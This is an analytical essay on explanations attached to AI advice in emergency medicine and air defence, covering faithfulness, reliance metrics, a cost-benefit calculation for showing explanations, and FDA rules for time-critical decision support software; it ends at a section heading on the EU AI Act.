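# Explanations of AI advice in urgent medical and military decisions, and what happens when they are false

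## What an AI explanation is and the ways it can be false

Hospitals and armed forces increasingly use decision support systems, software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Many of these systems show an explanation next to their advice, meaning whatever the system gives its user as the reason for an output, such as a coloured overlay on a scan, a list of factors, some similar past cases or a few sentences of text. An explanation can be false, and a doctor or soldier with a minute to act and a life at stake will often have no way to find out.

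In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman comes to an emergency department at three in the morning, a week after bowel surgery. The hospital's software raises an alert for sepsis, a runaway response to infection that can kill within hours, and lists three reasons: a heart rate of 118, a temperature of 38.6 °C and recent surgery. All three are true, and a doctor would find them sensible, but the list omits what raised the score, which was a blood culture that a nurse had ordered twenty minutes earlier. In the records on which the developers trained the model, patients with blood cultures ordered at night often turned out to have sepsis, so the model learned to give such patients higher scores.

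An air-defence display labels an approaching aircraft hostile and lists the reasons beside the label: the aircraft is descending towards the battery, does not answer identification signals and is outside the civil air corridor. The crew has about ninety seconds to decide. The list accurately describes what drove the model's output, but the aircraft is actually climbing. The tracking software has confused it with another aircraft and assigned it that aircraft's altitude readings.

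### Faithful, plausible and factually correct

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the model's output, and plausible if it convinces the user. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out this distinction in the form that later work cites. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), a study of chest X-ray reading, adds factual correctness, which means that what the explanation states about the patient is true. The sepsis list is plausible and factually correct but unfaithful, while the air-defence list is plausible and faithful but factually wrong. Both count as false explanations, but the two faults need different checks. A nurse can confirm the heart rate in seconds by taking a pulse, but nobody at the bedside can confirm that the heart rate affected the score.

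Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because someone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People judge how plausible it is instead. Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would decide better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

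*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, as a faithful one should. If heart rate drives the sepsis score, the score should fall when the heart rate does. Like all available measures of faithfulness, this one is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that each measure rests on its own assumptions and may capture a different aspect of faithfulness.

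Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. How much loss matters to a user is an open question. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted stretches of a graph. The highlights overlapped with the true cause by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. Participants made worse predictions at 70 and 55 percent than at 100. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive.

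Researchers use the same terms differently, which can mislead anyone comparing their papers. Baer and colleagues use "correctness" to mean faithfulness, while Kayser and colleagues use it to mean truth about the patient. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "faithful". Some authors mean that a text stays true to the material the user supplied, and others mean that it reflects the model's own reasoning. Only the second sense applies here.

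### How systems produce their explanations

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that supposedly drove the output. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes two main ways of making one. Software can work backwards through the network and compute how sensitive the output is to each point in the image, or it can alter parts of the image and compare the new output with the old.

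A factor list gives each input a weight. A developer can read these weights directly from a simple scoring model, but for a complex model the list usually comes from a second model. LIME, a common method, makes small changes to the patient's data, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The user sees the simple model's weights. Hildt warns in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that such an approximation may misrepresent the original model. She describes a study that trained three neural networks to grade dementia from brain scans, each with over 82 percent accuracy, and applied LIME to all three. The highlighted brain regions overlapped only partly. Each map may have described its own network accurately, but a doctor who saw only one could not tell whether it did.

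To explain advice by similar cases, a system searches its stored examples and shows the user the few that its model treats as most like the current case. The user has to guess what made them alike.

A written rationale is a reason given in ordinary language, now usually by a large language model. Its relation to the decision varies. In the system that Kayser and colleagues built, the network first picked a finding such as pneumonia, and a text generator then wrote a justification for it in a style learned from real radiology reports. A general-purpose language model may give both the answer and the reason for it. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), a separate method calculates weights and a language model puts them into sentences, so errors can enter at either step. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a generator trained on human explanations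 carries no guarantee of faithfulness, since its training rewards plausibility.

### Right or wrong advice, right or wrong explanation

The advice and its explanation can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Kayser and colleagues named them and illustrated each with a chest X-ray. Three radiologists had rated the factual correctness of every explanation from 1 to 7, and a "right" explanation in the table is one in the upper half of those ratings.

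| Advice | Explanation | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Convincing | The system correctly finds pneumonia and gives good grounds. Clinicians mostly agree with it. |
| Right | Wrong | Confusing | The system correctly finds aspiration (food or fluid in the airways) but gives poor grounds. Clinicians do worse than with no explanation. |
| Wrong | Wrong | Revealing | The system wrongly suggests atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), and its poor grounds help clinicians notice the error. |
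| Wrong | Right | Misleading | The system wrongly suggests bleeding into the air sacs but gives highly rated grounds, and clinicians go along with it. |

Wrong advice can come with a correct explanation, because true facts can support a wrong conclusion. For example, a fast pulse and a fever fit both sepsis and heatstroke, so an AI could report them accurately and still recommend treatment for the wrong condition.

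*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, highlights two mismatches, persuasive reasons for wrong advice and confusing reasons for correct advice, and describes the first as perhaps the worse. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) use the term "white box paradox" for the undue reliance that the first can produce. The second has had less attention, but it can also kill in an emergency, because a doctor who sees a silly reason may dismiss a correct alarm.

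Most experiments vary only whether the advice is right. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) sorted 26 earlier studies by whether the advice and the explanation were correct, and 21 of them used only correct explanations. Three studies included correct advice with an incorrect explanation. One of these was *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), in which 136 people identified birds. *Don't Be Fooled* also reports a new experiment in which 160 people classified buildings by style. Some got no help, some got only correct advice, and the rest got correct advice with either a correct or an incorrect explanation. Any difference between the two groups that got explanations must therefore come from the explanation.

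That separation matters because the two kinds of error tend to occur together. Kayser and colleagues found that wrong advice generally came with much less accurate explanations, so a trial that varies only the advice cannot show how much of the harm or rescue the explanation caused. The few studies that do vary the explanation mostly vary its factual content. An explanation that is true about the patient but false about the model, like the sepsis list, would count as correct in Kayser's grid.

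### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. One can occur without the other. For example, a crew may distrust its display but still follow it because they have nothing better. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability on the case at hand.

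Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Automation bias, which contributes to overreliance, is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to miss what it did not flag, despite contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion, which contributes to underreliance, is giving less weight to advice because it came from a machine. However, we cannot tell from people's behaviour alone why they followed or rejected advice. Hildt describes a trial in Copenhagen in which software listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrest, without giving reasons. The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those who worked alone. Aversion might explain this, but so might the missing reasons, poor training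 or the relatively high number of false alarms, and no study has established which.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two measures that many later experiments use. Participants judge each case alone, then see the advice, then judge again. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first judgments that people correct after good advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first judgments that they keep against bad advice. Both run from 0 to 100 percent, and higher is better for both. Suppose a group of doctors judges 200 possible sepsis cases:

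| First judgment | Advice | Cases | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 26 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Right | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 | 15 |

RAIR = 26 / 40 = 65 percent

RSR = 12 / 20 = 60 percent

The doctors were right in 145 cases before the advice and in 163 after it. Suppose the software adds fluent written rationales that make its advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. The doctors now correct 32 of their 40 errors but keep only 6 of the 20 right judgments, so RAIR rises to 80 percent and RSR falls to 30 percent. They are still right in 163 cases. A trial that reported only accuracy would therefore show no effect from the rationales, even though the number of patients whose doctor gave up a correct judgment rose from 8 to 14.

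Schemmer and colleagues leave the bottom two rows out of both measures because, when the doctor and the software agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the software. Older studies use what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls the traditional view, which counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance. In the table, that definition gives 23 of 35 cases, or 66 percent, while the stricter count gives 8 of 20, or 40 percent. Overreliance figures from different papers are often not comparable for this reason.

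In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, about 200 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 30 to 39 percent, a result of borderline statistical significance, and left RSR at about 70 percent. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) applied the measures to 46 physicians answering dermatology questions and found an RAIR of 64.3 percent and an RSR of 64.6 percent. The RSR figure rests on 48 of the study's 736 decisions. Cases in which a competent doctor receives bad advice matter most for safety, but even a fairly large study yields few of them.

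Both measures also need a first judgment made without the machine. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected one. Urgent work often does not allow it. For example, when the hostile label appears together with the aircraft, the operator never forms an independent view, so no one can measure a change from it. In addition, 20 of the 22 experiments tested laypeople.

### When the user needs the explanation

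A decision is time-critical when the user must make it before they could independently check the basis of the advice. Medical regulators use similar language for some software. Whether a decision is time-critical depends on what the user has to check as well as how long they have. Ninety seconds is enough time to take a pulse, but not to discover that tracking software has swapped two aircraft. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let them verify the advice. If that is right, an explanation loses most of its benefit in a time-critical decision but remains just as persuasive. Reading an explanation also takes time. Kayser and colleagues' participants spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 42.8 seconds on one with a written rationale.

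People also need explanations well before and well after the decision. Before a model is used, developers want to know what it has learned, regulators or commanders must decide whether to approve it, and staff have to learn where it fails. They have time to examine hundreds of cases, and faithfulness matters most to them. A faithful list would have exposed the blood-culture shortcut during testing, whereas the plausible one would have made the flawed model more likely to be approved and used in every ward that bought it.

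During the decision, the user has one case and little time, and judges the explanation mostly by whether it seems plausible. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who follows flawed treatment advice simply because the explanation does not conflict with what the doctor already believes, even though the model works differently from how the explanation describes.

After the decision, hospital or military investigators ask why the system gave the advice and whether the user was reasonable to follow it. They need a faithful explanation to answer the first question, but to judge the user's decision they need the explanation that was on the screen, even if it was false. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* notes that explanation tools can give different results for the same data and model. If the hospital didn't store the original, an investigator who reruns the software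 a month later may get an explanation different from the one the doctor saw.

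## Why the standard is higher when time is short and errors kill

The argument for holding explanations to a higher standard in emergencies and combat has four premises: errors are grave and often irreversible, users cannot check the advice in time, users are still responsible for the decision, and a false reason can lead a user who doubts the advice to act on it. These premises hold to different degrees in medicine and in war, and the first supports a higher standard less than it seems to.

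### The premises in medicine and in war

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements. In a high-stakes decision, even one false positive or false negative could be too many. But failing to act can also kill. Suppose software flags an emergency call as a cardiac arrest. If the dispatcher wrongly believes it, a bystander starts chest compressions on someone who does not need them and, as Hildt notes, the ambulance trip may leave another patient waiting. If the dispatcher wrongly dismisses it, the patient will probably die. An explanation that made dispatchers act on more alerts could save lives overall even if it was sometimes false.

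Grave errors therefore justify a stricter standard only where acting on wrong advice does more harm than acting on right advice does good. This can be true of risky surgery on a frail patient. It is also true of many planned strikes, because an attacker who is unsure can often wait. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, assumes that developers acting in good faith will set weapons to miss some real targets in order to hit fewer wrong ones. A ship's crew facing what may be an incoming missile cannot wait, and either firing wrongly or failing to fire can kill many people.

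Doctors can usually check advice more easily than soldiers can. They can examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, and they can stop some treatments, such as antibiotics, a few hours after starting them. Diseases can mimic one another, but they do not adapt to a hospital's software. An air-defence operator can consult only other sensors, and the enemy may be deceiving those too. A decoy transmitter can imitate a radar, and an aircraft can broadcast a false identity. The explanation may then accurately list the signals the system used, even though the enemy sent them to deceive it.

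Ras and colleagues write that explanations for time-critical use must be quick to compute and simple to read, and that few existing methods are suitable. Hildt adds that an emergency dispatcher would have to see at once whether an explanation is plausible. A designer could meet both demands with an explanation that people would readily believe but could not check.

Users who are responsible for acting on AI advice are entitled to good reasons for it. Hildt reports the view that it is unfair to hold doctors liable for harm from advice whose basis they could not know. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) notes that possible liability affects how physicians behave, and calls for explanations that let them reconstruct which factors were crucial. But doctors may also follow a tool to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a sensible-looking list of reasons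 makes that choice easier to defend.

Responsibility does not always require an explanation, though. Wood thinks it is reasonable to hold the handler of a combat dog responsible for its mistakes, even though nobody can know the dog's reasons. The handler has to know when the dog is reliable. A doctor or commander could likewise rely on the AI's good track record, which might serve them better than a false explanation.

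The claim that false reasons turn doubt into action is empirical. Wood argues that soldiers who have seen a system perform well, and have come to treat its explanations as justifications, may not notice a flawed explanation at the pace of modern combat, but he offers no measurements. Medical researchers have some measurements, which allow a rough calculation of when an explanation is worth showing.

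### When an explanation does more good than harm

Let p be the chance that the advice is right. Let g be the accuracy that an explanation adds when the advice is right, and l the accuracy that it costs when the advice is wrong. Let k be the weight of a harmful error against a benefit of the same size. The explanation helps only if

p · g > (1 − p) · k · l

Researchers can estimate p, g and l from experiments, but the value of k is a judgment about what is at stake, and it will differ between a dispatcher and a bomber crew.

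The other three numbers come from an experiment in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan and gave each 15 written cases from a Chinese exam bank. Each case listed five drugs, one of them correct. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs by how likely they thought each was to be correct. Then they saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have since far surpassed, and divided the points again. They earned more money for putting points on the correct drug, and their accuracy also increased a donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease. GPT-4o chose the correct drug in 73.4 percent of the bank's cases. The students averaged 61.7 percent on ten similar questions beforehand.

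The students drew cards to decide which form of the AI's advice they would see. About half saw the advice alone, and the others also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning. Within each half, some saw a single recommendation and some saw the AI's two best options with probabilities. In one case, a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack needed a drug for his blood fats. The AI gave atorvastatin a probability of 70 percent and fenofibrate 30 percent. The explanation compared his readings with target values and described atorvastatin as a first-line drug.

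The students made 3,855 decisions. The table shows the average share of points that they finally put on the correct drug.

| AI advice | Without explanation | With explanation | Effect of explanation | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points | +4.9 to +7.7 |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points | −8.0 to −1.8 |

With p = 0.73, g = 6.3 and l = 4.9, the net effect is

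k = 1: 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 1 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = +3.3 points

k = 5: 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 5 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 6.6 = −2.0 points

The explanations were worth showing only if k, the harm done by an error divided by the good done by a correct decision, is below about 3.5. This threshold is uncertain, ranging from about 1.7 at the least favourable ends of both confidence intervals to about 11 at the most favourable ends. Khanna and colleagues effectively set k at 1 in their own cost estimates, which price every diagnostic error at $11,000.

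A higher k is acceptable when the AI is more accurate, because it gives wrong advice less often. The last column below assumes that g and l stay the same as the AI improves, which nobody has tested.

| Weight of an error (k) | Net effect at p = 0.73 | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.3 | 44% |
| 5 | −2.0 | 80% |
| 10 | −8.6 | 89% |
| 20 | −21.9 | 94% |

These averages combine two groups of students with very different results. Among students whose first choice was correct, explanations added 0.6 points when the AI was right and subtracted 14.4 when it was wrong. Among those whose first choice was wrong, explanations added 13.9 points when the AI was right and subtracted 1.3 when it was wrong. For the first group, even with k = 1, the AI would have to be right in 96 percent of cases for the gains from explanations to offset the losses. An experienced emergency doctor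 will be right at first more often than a student, so the overall figure may overstate how much explanations would help experts.

When the AI was wrong, explanations made the students more confident as well as less accurate. Khanna and colleagues measured confidence by adding up the squares of a student's five probabilities, which gives 0.2 for someone who spreads the points evenly and 1 for someone who puts them all on one drug. Explanations of wrong advice raised average confidence from 0.840 to 0.886. Showing the AI's probabilities did not protect the students. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with the probabilities and 3.1 points without them, although the margins of error are too wide to establish that the probabilities made things worse.

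Most of the damage came from the wrong advice itself. Students who had first chosen the correct drug put only 35.7 percent of their points on it after seeing wrong advice without an explanation, and 21.3 percent when the advice came with one. Removing explanations would therefore leave much of the overreliance in place.

The numbers come from students answering exam questions. Khanna and colleagues suggest that doctors short of time would be more susceptible, but they did not test this. Their theory also assumes that the AI's explanations are equally persuasive whether its advice is right or wrong, and they did not have anyone rate whether the explanations were true. In the X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, wrong advice tended to come with visibly worse reasons, and l will be smaller where that happens.

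### What happens when time runs out

A user who has time may catch the error before acting on it. Let L be the accuracy that an explanation costs when nobody checks further, and c the chance that a check exposes the wrong advice in time. Then

l = (1 − c) · L

The students could not examine a patient or order a test, so 4.9 points is a reasonable value for L. The explanation breaks even when c, the share of errors that users catch, is about 30 percent with k = 5 or about 65 percent with k = 10.

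Suppose a doctor with ten minutes catches 60 percent of wrong recommendations, a doctor with one minute catches 20 percent, and a doctor with ten seconds catches none. These catch rates are invented, but they show how the same explanation can go from useful to harmful when k = 5:

| Time to check | Errors caught (c) | Cost when advice is wrong (l) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 60% | 2.0 points | +2.0 |
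| One minute | 20% | 3.9 points | −0.7 |
| Ten seconds | 0% | 4.9 points | −2.0 |

Experiments would need to test whether people actually check less under time pressure. People might compensate by ignoring the explanation, which would shrink both g and l. The calculation also leaves out the time spent reading the explanation, and in a cardiac arrest or a missile attack that delay can itself cause harm.

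More time does not help if the check cannot reveal the fault. All three reasons on the sepsis alert would pass the doctor's check, and she might trust the alert more because she had checked them. The value of c can stay close to zero, however long she has, if the explanation is true about the patient but unfaithful to the model.

### Alternatives to explaining the advice

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants developers to build interpretable models instead of attaching explanations to models that nobody can follow. A simple example is a short points score that lets a doctor see what each symptom adds. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out her reasoning. An explanation that matched everything the model computes could replace the model, so a separate, simpler explanation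 must be wrong somewhere. Wood describes one of her illustrations, in which two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog look almost identical, although one marks the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other marks the evidence that it is a flute.

An interpretable model prevents unfaithful explanations because the user reads the calculation itself. It does not prevent factual errors. If it is given another aircraft's altitude, it will calculate correctly from the wrong number. The user still needs time to read the calculation and notice what is wrong with it.

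*The Secrets of Machine Learning* argues that it is unclear whether any high-stakes decision needs a black box, meaning a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow. Critics worry that interpretable models will be less accurate, but the paper says most developers never try to build one. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than simpler models did. However, it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because they had died less often after hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the network to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died as a result. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma.

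People who put accuracy first draw a different lesson from that case. The network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and the mistake would have been to use it for another decision without testing it first. They add that medicine has never depended on knowing why treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons, meanwhile, performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed it was false. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because its output can be explained will miss more diagnoses. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) reports a similar position, that health workers care more about proven performance than about an explanation of how the system produced its output.

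Khanna's figures allow a rough estimate of how much extra AI accuracy would make up for the loss of explanations. With k = 1, and if students responded to advice as they did in the experiment, an AI that was right 77.5 percent of the time and gave no reasons would have led to the same average accuracy as the 73 percent AI with reasons. If removing explanations, or the effort spent on them, raised AI accuracy by more than 4.5 points, patients would benefit. The case for accuracy is stronger when k is higher.

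This argument assumes that people will use an accurate system that gives no reasons. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to the charge that favouring interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice" by noting that clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. Accurate advice saves no lives if clinicians ignore it, and the Copenhagen dispatchers who gained little from accurate but unexplained alerts may be an example. Blackman's 2025 review of the arguments on both sides finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. That seems right when a clinician has other evidence to weigh. In a time-critical decision, the clinician may have little besides the advice, so there is little difference between an AI that supports the decision and one that makes it.

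Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on medical AI, and her colleagues made a narrower argument in 2021. As Hatherley and colleagues summarise it, an explanation of how a model reached its answer does not show that anyone should accept the answer. Even an accurate explanation may describe a bad inference. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend validating the whole system thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals, and not treating explanations as a guarantee for the patient at hand. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with nearly fifty authors including Ghassemi, goes further and proposes that experts test and certify what AI systems do, instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. It still considers explanation tools useful for finding faults during development. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer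 Imaging* (2026) still finds after-the-fact explanations unstable and only partly faithful to the model.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgment, and scientists learn from models they know are simplified. They also cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone. The radiologists followed right advice more often and overruled wrong advice more often, so l in the rule was negative. If that result held in emergencies, explanations would be worth showing at any value of k. However, it conflicts with the Wuhan result, and the two experiments differ in task, participants and type of explanation, so neither shows what would happen in a resuscitation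 room.

Validation also has a weakness, because it measures p over many past cases. A doctor with one patient needs to know whether the advice is wrong in this case, and she can't learn that from the average or from a persuasive explanation. In war, even the average may not hold, because a system that was right in 95 percent of trials can be wrong nearly every time once an enemy learns which inputs make it fail.

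Wood proposes that soldiers need predictability, while engineers need explanations, which they can use to train a system and find out why it went wrong. When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody reads its explanations during the mission. When a person does supervise it, Wood thinks an explanation short enough to read in combat will probably leave out the subtle factors behind the decision, while one that includes them will take too long to read and may require a computer scientist to understand. He also fears that commanders will treat explainability as a "check box" and give a system to people who have trained only on similar ones.

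Wood would instead pair each system, or a small linked group, with a handler who trains alongside it. A combat dog's handler can predict the dog better than a psychologist who knows more about why dogs behave as they do, because the handler has seen this dog in many situations. Similarly, an operator might learn that a display is reliable over open water but poor near civil air routes. The operator thus learns p for the situation at hand before the emergency, when there is time. He cites the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the American cruiser *Vincennes* as a disaster that better teamwork between people and machines could have prevented, but that explanations would not have.

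The argument is persuasive about training, but Wood presents no trial comparing handlers with users who receive explanations. The argument also depends on feedback, which a dog's handler gets by seeing what the dog did. Khanna and colleagues note that doctors often never learn whether the AI's advice was right. Familiarity is weakest in situations that training did not include, and an enemy will try to create them.

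## What medical regulators and the law of war require

In the United States, whether the government regulates software that makes clinical recommendations depends partly on how much time a clinician has to check them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act includes duties on transparency and human oversight, but the EU has postponed them. The law of war requires commanders to judge reasonably and to verify what they can, and it is debatable whether they can do so with software that gives no reasons.

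### The four American criteria

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA does not examine such software before hospitals use it. To qualify, a product must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
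2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single blood test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

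Software that reads chest X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how well it explains its output. The fourth criterion matters most for software that works from written records, as many sepsis alerts do.

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or corrupted data. One of FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the criterion even though its use is not urgent and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It fails because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the training and test data, and does not tell the doctor which key variables influenced the recommendation.

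For exempt software, the clinician's review replaces the FDA's. A false explanation is especially dangerous here, because no regulator has checked how well the product performs. The FDA expects makers to identify the inputs but does not ask them to prove that the variables shown to the clinician drove the output. The maker of the sepsis alert in the first section could list blood-culture orders among two hundred inputs without knowing that they had raised this patient's score.

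The FDA notes that some makers may need to run usability tests. At a public briefing on 11 March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the FDA official Aneesh Deoras said the agency has no specific recommendations on which tests would be enough. He also confirmed that software built on a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. A usability test could show that doctors understood a written rationale and felt able to judge it, even if the rationale was false.

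### Why urgent software fails the fourth criterion

FDA does not accept that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review its basis. It illustrates the difference with pairs of similar products:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours from the same information |
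| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

FDA treats the products on the left as failing the third criterion because each gives a single answer. It has decided not to enforce device rules against such products if only one answer is clinically appropriate and they meet the other criteria.

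FDA would treat the two cardiovascular programs differently even if they used the same inputs and displayed the same explanation. A better explanation does not exempt an urgent tool from regulation as a device, even if the tool is transparent. For example, FDA's list of devices includes software that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug. The list also includes alerts for sepsis and stroke.

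None of this bans urgent software. A device maker has to meet the FDA's requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale, and the agency assesses whether the product is safe and effective. Reviewers can look at results from many patients, which a doctor at the bedside cannot do. How much they learn depends on how the device reaches the market. Many devices are cleared because their makers show they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, which may not require a trial to test whether patients do better.

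FDA now ties urgency to the fourth criterion, but its final guidance of September 2022 tied it to the third. The law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* describes how that guidance narrowed the exemption compared with a 2019 draft. Software met the third criterion only if it was "not intended to support time-critical decision-making", a condition quoted in Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). The concern was that urgent advice would replace the clinician's judgment instead of supporting it.

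On 6 January 2026 FDA moved its urgency test to the fourth criterion but accidentally left references to urgency under the third, which it deleted in the version of 29 January. The law firm Covington concluded that the agency's overall approach to urgent software had not changed. The legal reason did change. The test used to concern how the software affects the doctor's judgment, and it now concerns whether the doctor has time to check the software's advice. The move also excludes urgent products from the new leniency for software that gives a single answer, because that leniency applies only to software that meets the fourth criterion.

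### The industry's objections

Companies' lawyers object that Congress never mentioned urgency. In 2022 the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson called the test an addition to the statute that handcuffs developers and physicians, according to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. He had a good point while the test belonged to the third criterion, since a recommendation is still a recommendation when the doctor has to act on it quickly. The objection is weaker now, because a company that designs an alert for a decision due in ninety seconds can hardly intend the doctor to review its basis first. The company could reply that its software enables review by displaying everything relevant, and that the patient's condition prevents it. Companies can still make that argument because FDA's guidance does not bind them.

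A second complaint concerns the evidence for FDA's claim that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, written in January 2026, the law firm Cooley objects that the agency supports this claim with a single aeronautics article from 2004, before smartphones were widespread. Cooley is right that FDA cites only one source, a paper by M.L. Cummings for an American aeronautics conference, which is thin support for a general claim about clinicians. A later section covers experiments with clinicians under time pressure, which test the claim more directly.

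FDA's rule is justified if clinicians are unlikely to catch wrong advice in time, even if automation bias does not rise with urgency. A doctor with one minute cannot read a validation study. If automation bias does rise with urgency, the case for outside review is stronger. The paper's age matters less than Cooley suggests, because smartphones have not given clinicians more time during a cardiac arrest. Physicians do make urgent decisions throughout their practice, as Cooley points out, but usually with instruments whose typical faults they have learned.

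The test's vagueness is a more serious problem. Covington notes that FDA did not define "time-critical" in 2022 or 2026. Cooley reads the guidance as covering recommendations that need a response within, for example, 24 hours. But at the March briefing, Deoras said that some software predicting harm within 24 hours may still pass the test. He added that use in acute care does not by itself make a product a device, and that even some alerts may be exempt if the clinician has enough time to consider their basis.

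FDA's examples are also hard to reconcile, and a developer could reasonably have classified the following two the other way round. FDA exempts software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood panel and suggests several intravenous fluids, provided that the doctor can review the basis for the suggestions. Software that uses daily heart rate and similar readings to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need hospital care counts as a device, partly because it "supports time-critical decision making", although FDA names no time limit.

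A fixed limit in hours would be clearer but often wrong, because the time needed depends on what the clinician has to check. FDA could instead ask makers to measure how long clinicians take to review the basis of a recommendation and compare that with how long they usually have. But a hospital that waits two years for device review of a useful sepsis alert may lose patients it could have saved. Neither Covington nor Cooley gives figures for such losses, so readers cannot tell from their criticism whether the rule does more harm than good.

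### The European Union's AI Act

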